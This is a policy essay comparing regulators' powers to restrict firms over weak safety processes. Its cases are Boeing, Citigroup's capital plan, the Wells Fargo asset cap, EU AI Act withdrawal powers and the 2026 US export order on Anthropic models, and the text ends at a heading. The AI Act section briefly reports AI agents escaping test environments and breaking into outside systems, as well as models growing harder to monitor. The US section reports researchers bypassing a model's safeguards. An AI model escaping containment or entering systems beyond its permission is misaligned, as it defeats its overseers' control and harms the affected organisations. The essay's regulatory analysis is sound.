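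Airlines and suppliers had the opposite complaint, since they bore part of the cost. Within a day or so of the freeze, Southwest Airlines cut the number of 737s it expected to receive in 2024. Lincoln Daily News' *FAA halt to Boeing MAX production expansion to hit airlines, suppliers* described the cut as an early sign of the freeze's effects. In 2025 Bryan Bedford, the FAA's new head, had to defend how long the agency was taking to decide on the first production increase. He said in American Machinist's *FAA Holding Up Boeing’s Production Rate* that the FAA was moving as fast as it reasonably could, though perhaps not as fast as Boeing would like.

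## Banks: capital plans and growth blocked for weak risk management

In March 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, refused to let Citigroup raise its dividend because it did not trust how the bank had planned for a severe recession. The Fed's own model had projected that Citigroup would come through one with more capital than it needed. In 2018 the Fed stopped Wells Fargo from growing because the bank managed its risks badly. In 2019 the Fed began to phase out its power to block dividend increases over poor planning. In 2026 two other bank regulators limited when they would treat a poor practice as grounds for action.

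### Two tests of a capital plan

A bank's capital is roughly what would be left for its shareholders if it sold everything it owned and paid its debts. Capital absorbs losses, so a bank with too little can fail in a recession. Dividends and share buybacks reduce capital, so each year the Fed made the largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) submit a plan for review showing how much they meant to pay out. Thirty companies took part in the 2014 review.

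For the quantitative test, the Fed modelled nine quarters of a severe recession and assumed that each bank made its planned payouts. The main measure was the tier 1 common ratio, which is a bank's common equity divided by its assets, weighted by risk. The ratio had to stay above 5% throughout. A bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets would need more than $50 billion of common equity at the worst point.

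In the qualitative test of a bank's own planning, according to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014), the Fed assessed whether the bank had captured the risks in all its activities, whether its assumptions and analysis were reasonable, and whether its governance and internal controls were good enough. It could object on these grounds even if the bank passed every numerical test. The Fed reasoned that one standard recession scenario can't capture the risks peculiar to each bank. For instance, a slump in shipping might ruin a bank that lends heavily to shipping companies but barely affect its rivals.

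After an objection on either ground, a bank needed the Fed's written consent to pay out any capital. The Fed had usually let banks keep paying what they had paid the year before but refused any increase. To object on qualitative grounds, the Fed had to find only that the bank's planning was deficient, and did not have to predict that the bank would run short of capital.

### Citigroup in 2014

Citigroup wanted to buy back $6.4 billion of its shares and raise its annual dividend from 4 cents a share to 20, according to Trefis' *Why The Fed Rejected Citigroup’s Capital Plan* (2014). In the Fed's hypothetical severe recession, Citigroup's capital ratio fell no lower than 6.5%, even with those payouts included. Eight banks whose plans the Fed accepted had lower ratios. The table shows all five banks that received objections and two that did not.

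| Bank | Lowest ratio in the severe recession | Fed's decision |
|---|---|---|
| RBS Citizens | 9.0% | Objection to planning process |
| Santander | 7.9% | Objection to planning process |
| HSBC | 6.6% | Objection to planning process |
| Citigroup | 6.5% | Objection to planning process |
| JPMorgan Chase | 5.5% | No objection |
| Bank of America | 5.3%, after reducing its planned payouts | No objection |
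| Zions | 4.4% | Objection to capital |

The Fed found that Citigroup was poor at projecting revenue and losses under stress for important parts of its global operations, and that the scenarios it designed for its own stress tests did not reflect the full range of its business. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before, and Citigroup had not improved enough. The Fed acknowledged that no single deficiency was serious enough to justify an objection, but said that together they cast doubt on the reliability of the capital planning process.

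This worry was sensible because the 6.5% came from the Fed's standard recession scenario, which was most likely to miss losses in the unusual foreign businesses that Citigroup could not forecast. But in its published reasons, the Fed did not estimate those losses or claim that they might use up the bank's margin of 1.5 percentage points, which would be $15 billion for a bank with $1 trillion in weighted assets.

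Bank of America and Goldman Sachs each fell below a required minimum in the Fed's first calculation and passed after cutting their planned payouts. Citigroup could not have passed by shrinking its buyback, because a smaller buyback would not have improved its forecasts. The Fed required "substantial remediation" before a bank resubmitted its plan, so Citigroup had to repair its forecasting and scenarios. It passed the following year.

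### Why the Fed gave up the qualitative objection

Zions knew exactly why it had failed, because its capital ratio was 4.4% and it needed 5%. A bank that failed on its planning had no such figure. The Fed published the subjects it would examine, but its reasons for rejecting Citigroup's plan included no passing score. Managers who knew their bank had several tolerable weaknesses could not tell how many would together lead the Fed to object.

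This opacity also gives the regulator wide discretion. The Fed expected more of the largest and most complex banks and had separate expectations for banks new to the review. Both policies are reasonable, but they make it hard for an outsider to tell whether the Fed treated two banks alike.

The Fed defended the lack of a uniform standard by arguing that banks differed too much in size, complexity and business for one to work. It also published a short explanation of each objection, and Citigroup, at least, had received warnings. A fixed checklist would have been easier to follow, but banks might have prepared for it and neglected the risks that the Fed wanted them to find themselves.

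In January 2017, the Federal Reserve's *Amendments to the Capital Plan and Stress Test Rules* ended its power to object on qualitative grounds to the capital plans of "large and noncomplex" firms. These were firms with $50 billion to $250 billion in total assets and less than $75 billion in nonbank assets, excluding banks whose failure would threaten the global financial system. The Federal Reserve said it wanted to reduce the burden on these firms and concentrate on the largest and most complex ones. It had proposed the change in September 2016, before that year's presidential election, so a change of government does not explain it.

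The same rule reduced how much a bank could pay out beyond its capital plan without asking permission. The limit fell from 1% of the bank's tier 1 capital to 0.25% (Federal Reserve, 2017).

In March 2019 the Fed began to phase out the qualitative objection for the remaining firms. A firm became exempt after taking part in four annual reviews and passing the qualitative assessment in the fourth. Thirteen of the 18 firms in that year's review qualified immediately, according to RegReport's *For 13 big financial firms, Fed won’t use ‘qualitative objection’* (2019), and the phase-out was due to finish by 2021. The ABA Banking Journal reported that the other five all had foreign parent companies.

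The Federal Reserve (2019) cited improvements in the largest firms' capital planning as its reason for abolishing the objection. If those improvements were real, they are some evidence that the objection worked. They are a weaker argument for abolishing it, because banks may have improved their planning partly to avoid the public embarrassment of a refusal.

### A cap on Wells Fargo's growth

In 2016 the public learned that Wells Fargo had opened millions of accounts without its customers' permission, and more scandals followed. On 2 February 2018 the Fed barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, when it had $1.95 trillion in assets, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018).

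In *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's strategy of putting growth ahead of managing risk. The bank had no effective system covering all its key risks, so news of serious breakdowns did not reach its board of directors as it should have. The Fed restrained Wells Fargo's expansion but let it go on taking deposits and making loans. The later cap on Boeing's production likewise limited growth without halting the existing business.

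The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist Issued Upon Consent* (2018) measured Wells Fargo's size as an average over two quarters, so the bank could briefly exceed the limit in one quarter without breaching the cap if it had been small enough in the quarter before. To get the cap lifted, Wells Fargo had to write plans for better board oversight and risk management, get the Fed to accept them, and carry them out. Outside experts acceptable to the Fed then had to review the results by 30 September 2018. The order also required a second outside review to check that the improvements lasted, but the bank could get the cap lifted without it.

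Wells Fargo executives expected to finish the work in 2018. Instead, the Fed rejected their plans several times, and the bank did not submit the outside review until 2024, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). The Fed removed the cap in an order dated 30 May 2025 and announced the decision on 3 June. It ended the remaining parts of the 2018 order in March 2026, after the second review (Federal Reserve, 2026).

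The delay was partly because the bank had far more faults than its executives had realised. Levitt's *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* describes a branch manager who opened a closet while looking into a complaint about an out-of-date balance and found a mound of unopened deposit bags. Wells Fargo had no adequate system to ensure that staff processed such deposits quickly. An inquiry confined to the unauthorised accounts would probably have missed this, which is an argument for restricting the whole bank until it had checked all of its thousands of processes.

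The order's wording also caused delays, because the bank and the Fed took months to agree on what it meant to "adopt and implement" the plans.

Wells Fargo at first estimated that the cap would reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. At the higher figure, the cap would have cost the bank under $3 billion over the seven years and four months it lasted. By June 2025, one estimate of the missed profits had reached about $39 billion. Such estimates assume that Wells Fargo would have grown about as fast as other banks without the cap. The trade publication Risk.net found that the assets of Wells Fargo's peers grew by between 18.5% and 141.8% while the cap was in force (*Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead*).

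That assumption may be too generous. InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* pointed out that even without the cap, the bank might have grown more slowly than its peers, and a bank known for opening fake accounts would presumably have lost some customers. The true cost was still probably many times what executives first expected, if only because they had planned for a restriction of about a year.

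The cap may have hurt Wells Fargo's customers. When the US government began emergency lending to small businesses in the pandemic, the bank calculated that it could arrange only $10 billion of loans before reaching the cap. The Fed then relaxed the cap for these loans. But Levitt reports that the bank had arranged only about $120 million when the first $349 billion of government money ran out days later. That was far below $10 billion, so the cap alone can't explain why so few of its customers got loans.

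### When a poor practice is "unsafe or unsound"

The Fed imposed the Wells Fargo cap under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 USC 1818), which lets bank regulators act on grounds that include an "unsafe or unsound practice". They can fine a bank or order it to stop the practice, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can also end its deposit insurance. Wells Fargo consented to the order and gave up its right to contest it, so no court had to decide whether weak risk management was enough to justify the cap.

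The Act does not define the phrase. The best-known definition comes from John Horne, a bank regulator whose statement Congress considered when it expanded these powers in 1966. Horne described conduct "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation" that, if continued, could cause abnormal risk, loss or damage to the bank, its shareholders or the insurance funds. A broad reading covers any imprudent practice that might lead to abnormal risk, while a narrow reading covers only those that threaten the bank's finances.

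Court decisions offer support for both readings. In 1978 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit wrote that Congress had left regulators to define and eradicate such practices over time. In 1981 the same court ruled that a regulator could not act for fear that the public would lose confidence in the fairness of a savings association's contracts. It thought that allowing this would lead to "open-ended supervision". Later decisions by other courts referred to practices that threaten a bank's financial integrity or stability.

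In October 2025 the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed a definition that adopts the narrow reading. They issued the final version on 27 August 2026, with an effective date of 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). It has two steps:

1. The practice must be contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation.
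2. If it continues, it must be likely to materially harm the bank's financial condition or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Alternatively, it must already have caused material financial harm.

*Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (OCC and FDIC, 2026) confirms that imprudence alone no longer makes a practice unsafe or unsound. As in the law on medical devices, the second step is less strict than it first appears, because a practice need only be "likely" to present a "risk" of loss to the fund. The agencies' example is a bank that has not arranged emergency funding. It may be financially healthy today, but it would be more likely to fail in a crisis.

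The Fed did not join the rule. It adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

The agencies received 36 comments on the proposal. Supporters complained that many findings by bank examiners had nothing to do with financial risk, and that staff spent more and more time satisfying them. One argued that examiners were making policy in private, one bank at a time, rather than through public rules as regulators should. The American Action Forum's *Bank Supervision* also favours tying supervision to material risk to reduce overreach by examiners, though it predicts that the outcome will depend on how the agencies apply the rule.

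Several opponents objected that once material harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it. Others worried about improbable but ruinous dangers, which a "likely" standard would seem to exclude. Opponents also argued that weak policies and procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that these commenters had not demonstrated the link and that the agencies' own supervisory experience did not support it. Whether the link exists is a disputed question of fact, and experience alone is a weak basis for settling it.

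The agencies' better reply was that they kept a weaker tool with a lower threshold. An examiner can issue a "matter requiring attention", which obliges a bank to correct a problem, if the bank is acting imprudently and material harm "could reasonably be expected" under foreseeable conditions. The agencies claim this standard would have let examiners act on Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses in 2022, before rising interest rates contributed to its failure. Examiners can also issue one for an actual violation of a banking law, without predicting material financial harm. But the tool addresses only part of the complaint about acting too late, because it requires a correction and does not itself block anything.

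Requiring financial harm also creates a problem with large banks. A $50 million loss might destroy a small bank but barely affect one the size of Wells Fargo. The agencies had planned to apply the definition to individual bankers too, but dropped the idea because a reckless lender at a giant bank might escape punishment and then do the same at a small one. For the banks themselves, they set a threshold for material harm that falls as a bank's size, complexity and other risks increase.

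If this definition had applied to the Fed in 2018, the Fed would have had more trouble justifying the Wells Fargo cap as a response to an unsafe practice. The order describes weak risk management and compliance rather than likely financial harm to the bank. The Fed might have argued that scandals lead to fines and lost business. It could also have relied on a violation of its own regulation on risk management, since section 8 separately covers violations of law and the new rule doesn't change that ground.

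### Acting early by an unstated standard

The qualitative objection let the Fed intervene while Citigroup still had ample capital, and fixing a forecast is much cheaper than rescuing a bank. But a regulator that acts this early has little evidence that it prevented any harm. The severe recession the Fed modeled did not happen in the period the model covered, so nobody knows whether Citigroup's poor forecasts would have cost it anything. The bank's shareholders missed out on a larger dividend and could not check the decision against a published threshold.

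The Wells Fargo cap was also open-ended, since the bank had to satisfy the Fed at every stage to be released. Yet it lasted more than seven years, under presidents of both parties. Sheila Bair, a Republican appointee who had chaired the FDIC, thought the cap was appropriate, though she was surprised it lasted so long. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, wanted regulators to use such caps more often. The visible harm to Wells Fargo's customers probably explains much of this support. A vague standard is easier to defend after a scandal, but by then the regulator has missed the chance to act early.

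A two-step test doesn't necessarily make the standard clearer. The OCC and FDIC wanted clarity, but they declined to list the generally accepted standards of prudent operation, express "likely" as a percentage, say how soon the harm must be expected or set an amount for "material" harm. They argued that numbers would give a false sense of precision. They left these questions to examiners' judgement, "based on objective facts and sound reasoning", and the Fed could have described its decision on Citigroup in much the same way.

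A regulator can make a process test clearer by stating what the process must contain. The Fed, for example, could have announced that a bank would fail if it did not project losses for every business above a certain size. Likewise, a rule for frontier models could require an outside evaluator to test the version the developer plans to release, for at least a set number of weeks. An inspector could have checked the version number and the dates and found that the evaluation of model A broke both requirements. The quality of the evaluator's work is harder to write into a rule, so the regulator would still have to judge it.

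## The EU AI Act: when the Commission can restrict a general-purpose model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. The EU AI Act requires serious concern about a risk before the Commission can ask for milder measures, such as extra safeguards, but it sets no such condition for taking a model off the market. By early December the Commission had announced no restriction of this kind, so no court has had to decide what the omission means.

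### What providers must do

Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists exemptions for free open-source models from the first two duties. Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. A provider's compliance with these rules does not show whether its model is dangerous.

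Article 55 covers safety. It applies only to models with systemic risk, which in the Act means a large-scale risk from a model's high-impact capabilities rather than a deficiency in the developer's process. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, the provider of such a model must:

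- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the model's development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

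All four duties require the provider to act, so a regulator can establish a breach without showing that the model is dangerous. Incident reporting and cybersecurity depend mostly on systems that serve all of a provider's models. Each evaluation covers one model, although the same team will usually apply the same methods to the next one. The duty to mitigate risks is closest to a rule about the model itself, because a regulator can hardly judge whether the mitigation is adequate without examining what the model can still do.

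The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, separates a company's safety processes from its individual models more clearly. A company that signs the code's safety chapter writes a framework describing how it assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models, and sends the AI Office a report on each model before release. If the framework allows outside evaluators only four days, the fault affects both model A and model B. If the framework allows six weeks but the developer gave evaluators less time for A, the fault would appear in A's report, and the regulator would have to read B's report to learn whether it happened again.

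Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 lets providers rely on it to demonstrate compliance until a European standard replaces it. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, and so carries the burden of proof on that point, much as Commonwealth Edison did at Byron.

### From questions to fines

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical dialogues with providers as the AI Office's preferred first step, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The table lists those powers in the order the Commission would probably use them.

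| Power | What the text requires first |
|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | No finding of a breach or a risk |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | A question about compliance that the provider's information has not settled, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 93(1)(a)) | Only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Request mitigation of a risk (Article 93(1)(b)) | The same, plus an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk |
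| Request restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | Only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Fine the provider (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach, or a failure to cooperate |

A company that tests its model poorly produces little evidence of the model's risks, but under Article 92 the Commission can run tests itself or appoint independent experts to do so. According to the recitals reproduced by Springlex (2024), a scientific panel can also prompt an investigation by alerting the AI Office to a model it suspects of posing a "concrete and identifiable risk".

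*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure for an evaluation, even beyond the access the provider gives its own employees. The Commission sets the time limit for providing access and can make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. The provider may not impose constraints that materially impede the work. When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider any contracts they held with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The evaluator who had four days with an early version of model A would have had far better conditions under these rules.

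If the Commission then wants a provider to change something, it uses Article 93. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue". If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request under Article 93. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million for ignoring a request to withdraw a model. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine.

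A fine also requires no finding of risk, so for fines the Act clearly uses the equivalent of a one-step test.

### Is non-compliance enough for withdrawal?

Point (b) of the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request mitigation when an evaluation has led to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". Point (c) allows it to request that providers "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model", but does not include that condition. Both powers apply only "where necessary and appropriate", under the article's opening words. The analysis below is a reading of the text, not settled law.

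The simplest interpretation is that the Commission can request a model's withdrawal for non-compliance alone. The legislature included a risk condition in point (b) but not in the next line, which suggests that it left the condition out deliberately. Recital 164, reproduced in Springlex (2024), supports this interpretation. Under the recital, compliance with the obligations should be enforceable, including through withdrawal. The phrase "identified systemic risks" appears there only in connection with mitigation measures. Recitals are not binding, but EU courts use them to interpret unclear provisions.

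If withdrawal also required proof of risk, a provider could in practice protect itself by obstructing the Commission. If it released a powerful model and refused to give the Commission access to evaluate it, the Commission couldn't complete the evaluation that point (b) requires, so it couldn't ask for mitigation. The provider might be fined, but it could keep selling the model for as long as it was willing to pay.

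Against this, it would be odd if the Commission needed an evaluation and serious concern to ask for a better filter, but not to ask a company to stop selling the model. A provider would also argue that "necessary" implies a purpose. If the purpose is to protect the public, the Commission must identify a danger that withdrawal would remove.

Proportionality, a general principle of EU law, strengthens the provider's case because it bars measures that go further than their aim requires. Withdrawing a widely used model because its provider published an incomplete summary of the training data would almost certainly fail that test, since a fine or an order to complete the summary would be enough. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier described the power as a last resort, telling reporters on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary"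 (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

But stubborn non-compliance can be a good enough reason to make a measure under point (c) proportionate. If a provider has ignored questions, a formal request and a fine, withdrawal may be the least severe measure that still has a chance of working. Risk would also matter, because the more capable the model, the less time the Commission should have to spend on milder steps. The Commission would weigh risk as one consideration among several, however, and would not have to prove it separately.

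This middle interpretation fits the text best. A breach alone can justify withdrawal if it is serious and lesser measures have failed or obviously would. A cautious Commission would still gather evidence of risk, because that would make the withdrawal much easier for a court to uphold. Point (c) also refers to "the model", in the singular, so the Commission would have to explain why the breach justified withdrawing that particular model. A failure in testing model A doesn't by itself justify withdrawing model B.

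### The missing reference to Article 55

Point (a) allows the Commission to ask providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54. It doesn't mention Article 55, which contains nearly everything the Act requires of a provider's safety process.

Read literally, point (c) would let the Commission ask a provider to withdraw a model because its adversarial testing is superficial, even when the Commission couldn't ask for better tests. It couldn't use point (a) to ask for them, because the duty to test is in Article 55, which point (a) doesn't cover. It couldn't use point (b) until its own evaluation had raised serious concern about a systemic risk.

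A provider could argue that the omission was deliberate, and that the legislature wanted the Commission to enforce safety duties through point (b), after finding a risk. On that view, using point (c) for a breach of Article 55 without finding a risk would evade the condition in point (b). The Commission could answer that Article 88 gives it the power to enforce the whole chapter on general-purpose models, including Article 55, and that it can fine a provider for breaching any relevant provision. The omission may also have been a drafting mistake. If so, the legislature did not correct it when it amended other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a regulation of 8 July 2026. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July marks no change to Article 93 or Article 101.

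The gap may matter less in practice. The AI Office can ask a provider for better tests in a dialogue, and the possibility of a fine gives the provider a reason to agree.

### Interim measures

The implementing regulation also gives the Commission a faster power. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if two conditions are met. First, it must make a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that the evidence appears on first examination to show a breach. Second, the matter must be urgent "due to a risk of serious damage" to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

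The regulation requires a link between the infringement and the risk, but it doesn't specify that the infringement must have caused the risk, or that the risk must be systemic in the Act's sense. This test also doesn't prove that an ordinary withdrawal requires a finding of risk. Urgency helps to justify acting on incomplete evidence when the Commission hasn't yet fully established an infringement, a justification it no longer needs once it has.

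A provider might also challenge the Commission's power to order a restriction at all. The Act authorised the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. It's not obvious that this includes blocking a model before proceedings begin. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to seek a restriction and that the regulation only adds an emergency procedure, but the regulation allows it to "order" a restriction, not just "request" one as Article 93 does.

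### How the Act treats AI systems

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, which are the products that companies build on models, such as a tool that ranks job applicants. National authorities enforce most of these rules, and the grounds for action are much easier to identify than they are for general-purpose models.

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. If an authority finds that such a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove the risk, according to Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024). The article therefore applies to a careful company's dangerous product, which neither a one-step nor a two-step test would stop. For general-purpose models, point (b) of Article 93 is similar because it depends on an evaluation, not on fault by the provider.

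Article 83 covers formal failures such as a missing CE marking (the EU's mark of conformity), an incorrect declaration of conformity or unavailable technical documentation. If the company doesn't correct the failure in the time the authority gives it, the authority can restrict, ban, recall or withdraw the system, according to the summary in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 83*. The uncorrected failure is enough on its own, even though these failures are far more trivial than poor safety testing.

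The comparison supports both sides of the argument about point (c). The legislature let authorities remove a product over paperwork, so it can't have thought that every withdrawal needs proof of danger. However, it defined that power in detail, with a list of failures and a period for correcting them. A provider could reasonably argue that the legislature would not have created a broader power over models by leaving out a condition.

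For some systems, the Act requires approval by a notified body, an outside organisation that certifies products before sale. Under Annex VII, the notified body separately assesses the company's quality management system, which covers how it designs, tests and monitors its products, and the technical documentation for each AI system. The company must pass both assessments, and a notified body that finds a problem has to decide which one it belongs to. General-purpose models need no equivalent certification. The Code's framework and model report resemble the two sets of documents assessed under Annex VII, but the provider does not need the Commission's approval of either before it releases a model.

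### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients and two sets of questions, one on safety and the other on copyright and transparency.

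The requests followed incidents over the summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. A misconfiguration had left those tests connected to the internet.

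In November, the Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had answered the August questions and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. She described the use of outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation without mentioning outside experts, whereas the Code calls for independent external evaluation, with exceptions. A provider that had signed the Code would find it hard to dispute the need for outside testing, but one that had not signed could argue that its own tests were adequate.

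On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which of them affected Europe, which models were responsible and how the companies had changed their practices (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The answers would give the Commission evidence about both the companies' processes and individual models, which is sensible while it doesn't know which it will need.

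Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, but the Commission still lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. If so, the regulator can't rely mainly on the companies' incident reports for evidence. The FDA has the same difficulty with device makers that mishandle complaints.

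Press reports in October said the Commission was already investigating the two companies, but in November Virkkunen described opening investigations only as a possible next step. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to use every power up to market removal and fines. Uuk reports that the signatories also complained that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations. The AI Office's access rights will achieve little if it lacks staff who can test a frontier model.

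The most recent step under the Act, a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The ban does not concern general-purpose models as such.

### Models that are still in testing

The incidents exposed a dispute about when the Act starts to apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act covers models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before that. Some lawyers conclude that an escape during testing falls outside the Act. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official agreed the Commission would not apply the rules to testing itself, but said they apply once a model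 leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

The official's position is hard to reconcile with the definition, because breaking into a company's servers is not an ordinary way of placing a model on the market. The Commission has a stronger case if the provider later releases the model. Article 55 then requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks from development as well as use, and an escape during testing is relevant to that assessment. The Commission could also ask whether the same weak containment puts models already on the market at risk.

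The limit matters for model B, which its developer has finished but not released. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so the Commission would probably know that B exists. But the Act has no approval stage at which the Commission could refuse B because of how the developer had tested A. The developer could release B on schedule, and the Commission could then demand information, evaluate the model and, if necessary, ask for its withdrawal. To keep B off the market from the first day, the Commission would have to use the interim power, which requires evidence of an urgent risk of serious damage, and nobody has such evidence about B.

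## The US order of June 2026 against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, about a day after Amazon warned the government of a flaw in one model's safeguards. The government had no law for blocking AI models, so it used export controls. The order named the two models and did not depend on any finding about how Anthropic tests or governs its work.

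### From voluntary review to a ban

On 2 June the president signed the executive order on voluntary review. The order, published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design the scheme. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Coverage therefore depends on what a model can do, and the order sets no standard for the developer's safety process. BGR Group (2026) reports that a draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners got it. The signed order allows 30 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14.

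Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June, before the review existed. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. In April Anthropic had judged a similar model, Mythos Preview, too good at finding software flaws for general release, so the argument for releasing Fable 5 rested on its safeguards.

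Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who claimed that the company had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of the safeguards. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. By the company's account, the government then called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

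The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026).

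### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions cited in the letter. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be put to military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia.

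Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis. But the law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

It is also doubtful that someone who sends a model a question and reads the answer has received an export. The user never gets the model's weights, the file of numbers needed to run a copy. Commerce issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

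Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the original's outputs. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this well by pointing out that the rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempts object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can work backwards from it to the source code.

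No court settled the question. Legion, a legal technology company with Canadian software developers, sued the US over the export controls on 23 June (Business Standard, *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*). It had dropped the case by 7 July, after Commerce lifted the controls (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

The directive did not breach the text of the executive order. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing applies only to the section on voluntary review, and section 5 leaves the agencies' existing powers unchanged. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) treats the directive as a reversal of the order's stance against licensing, which is fair as a description of policy.

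### Which risk was unacceptable?

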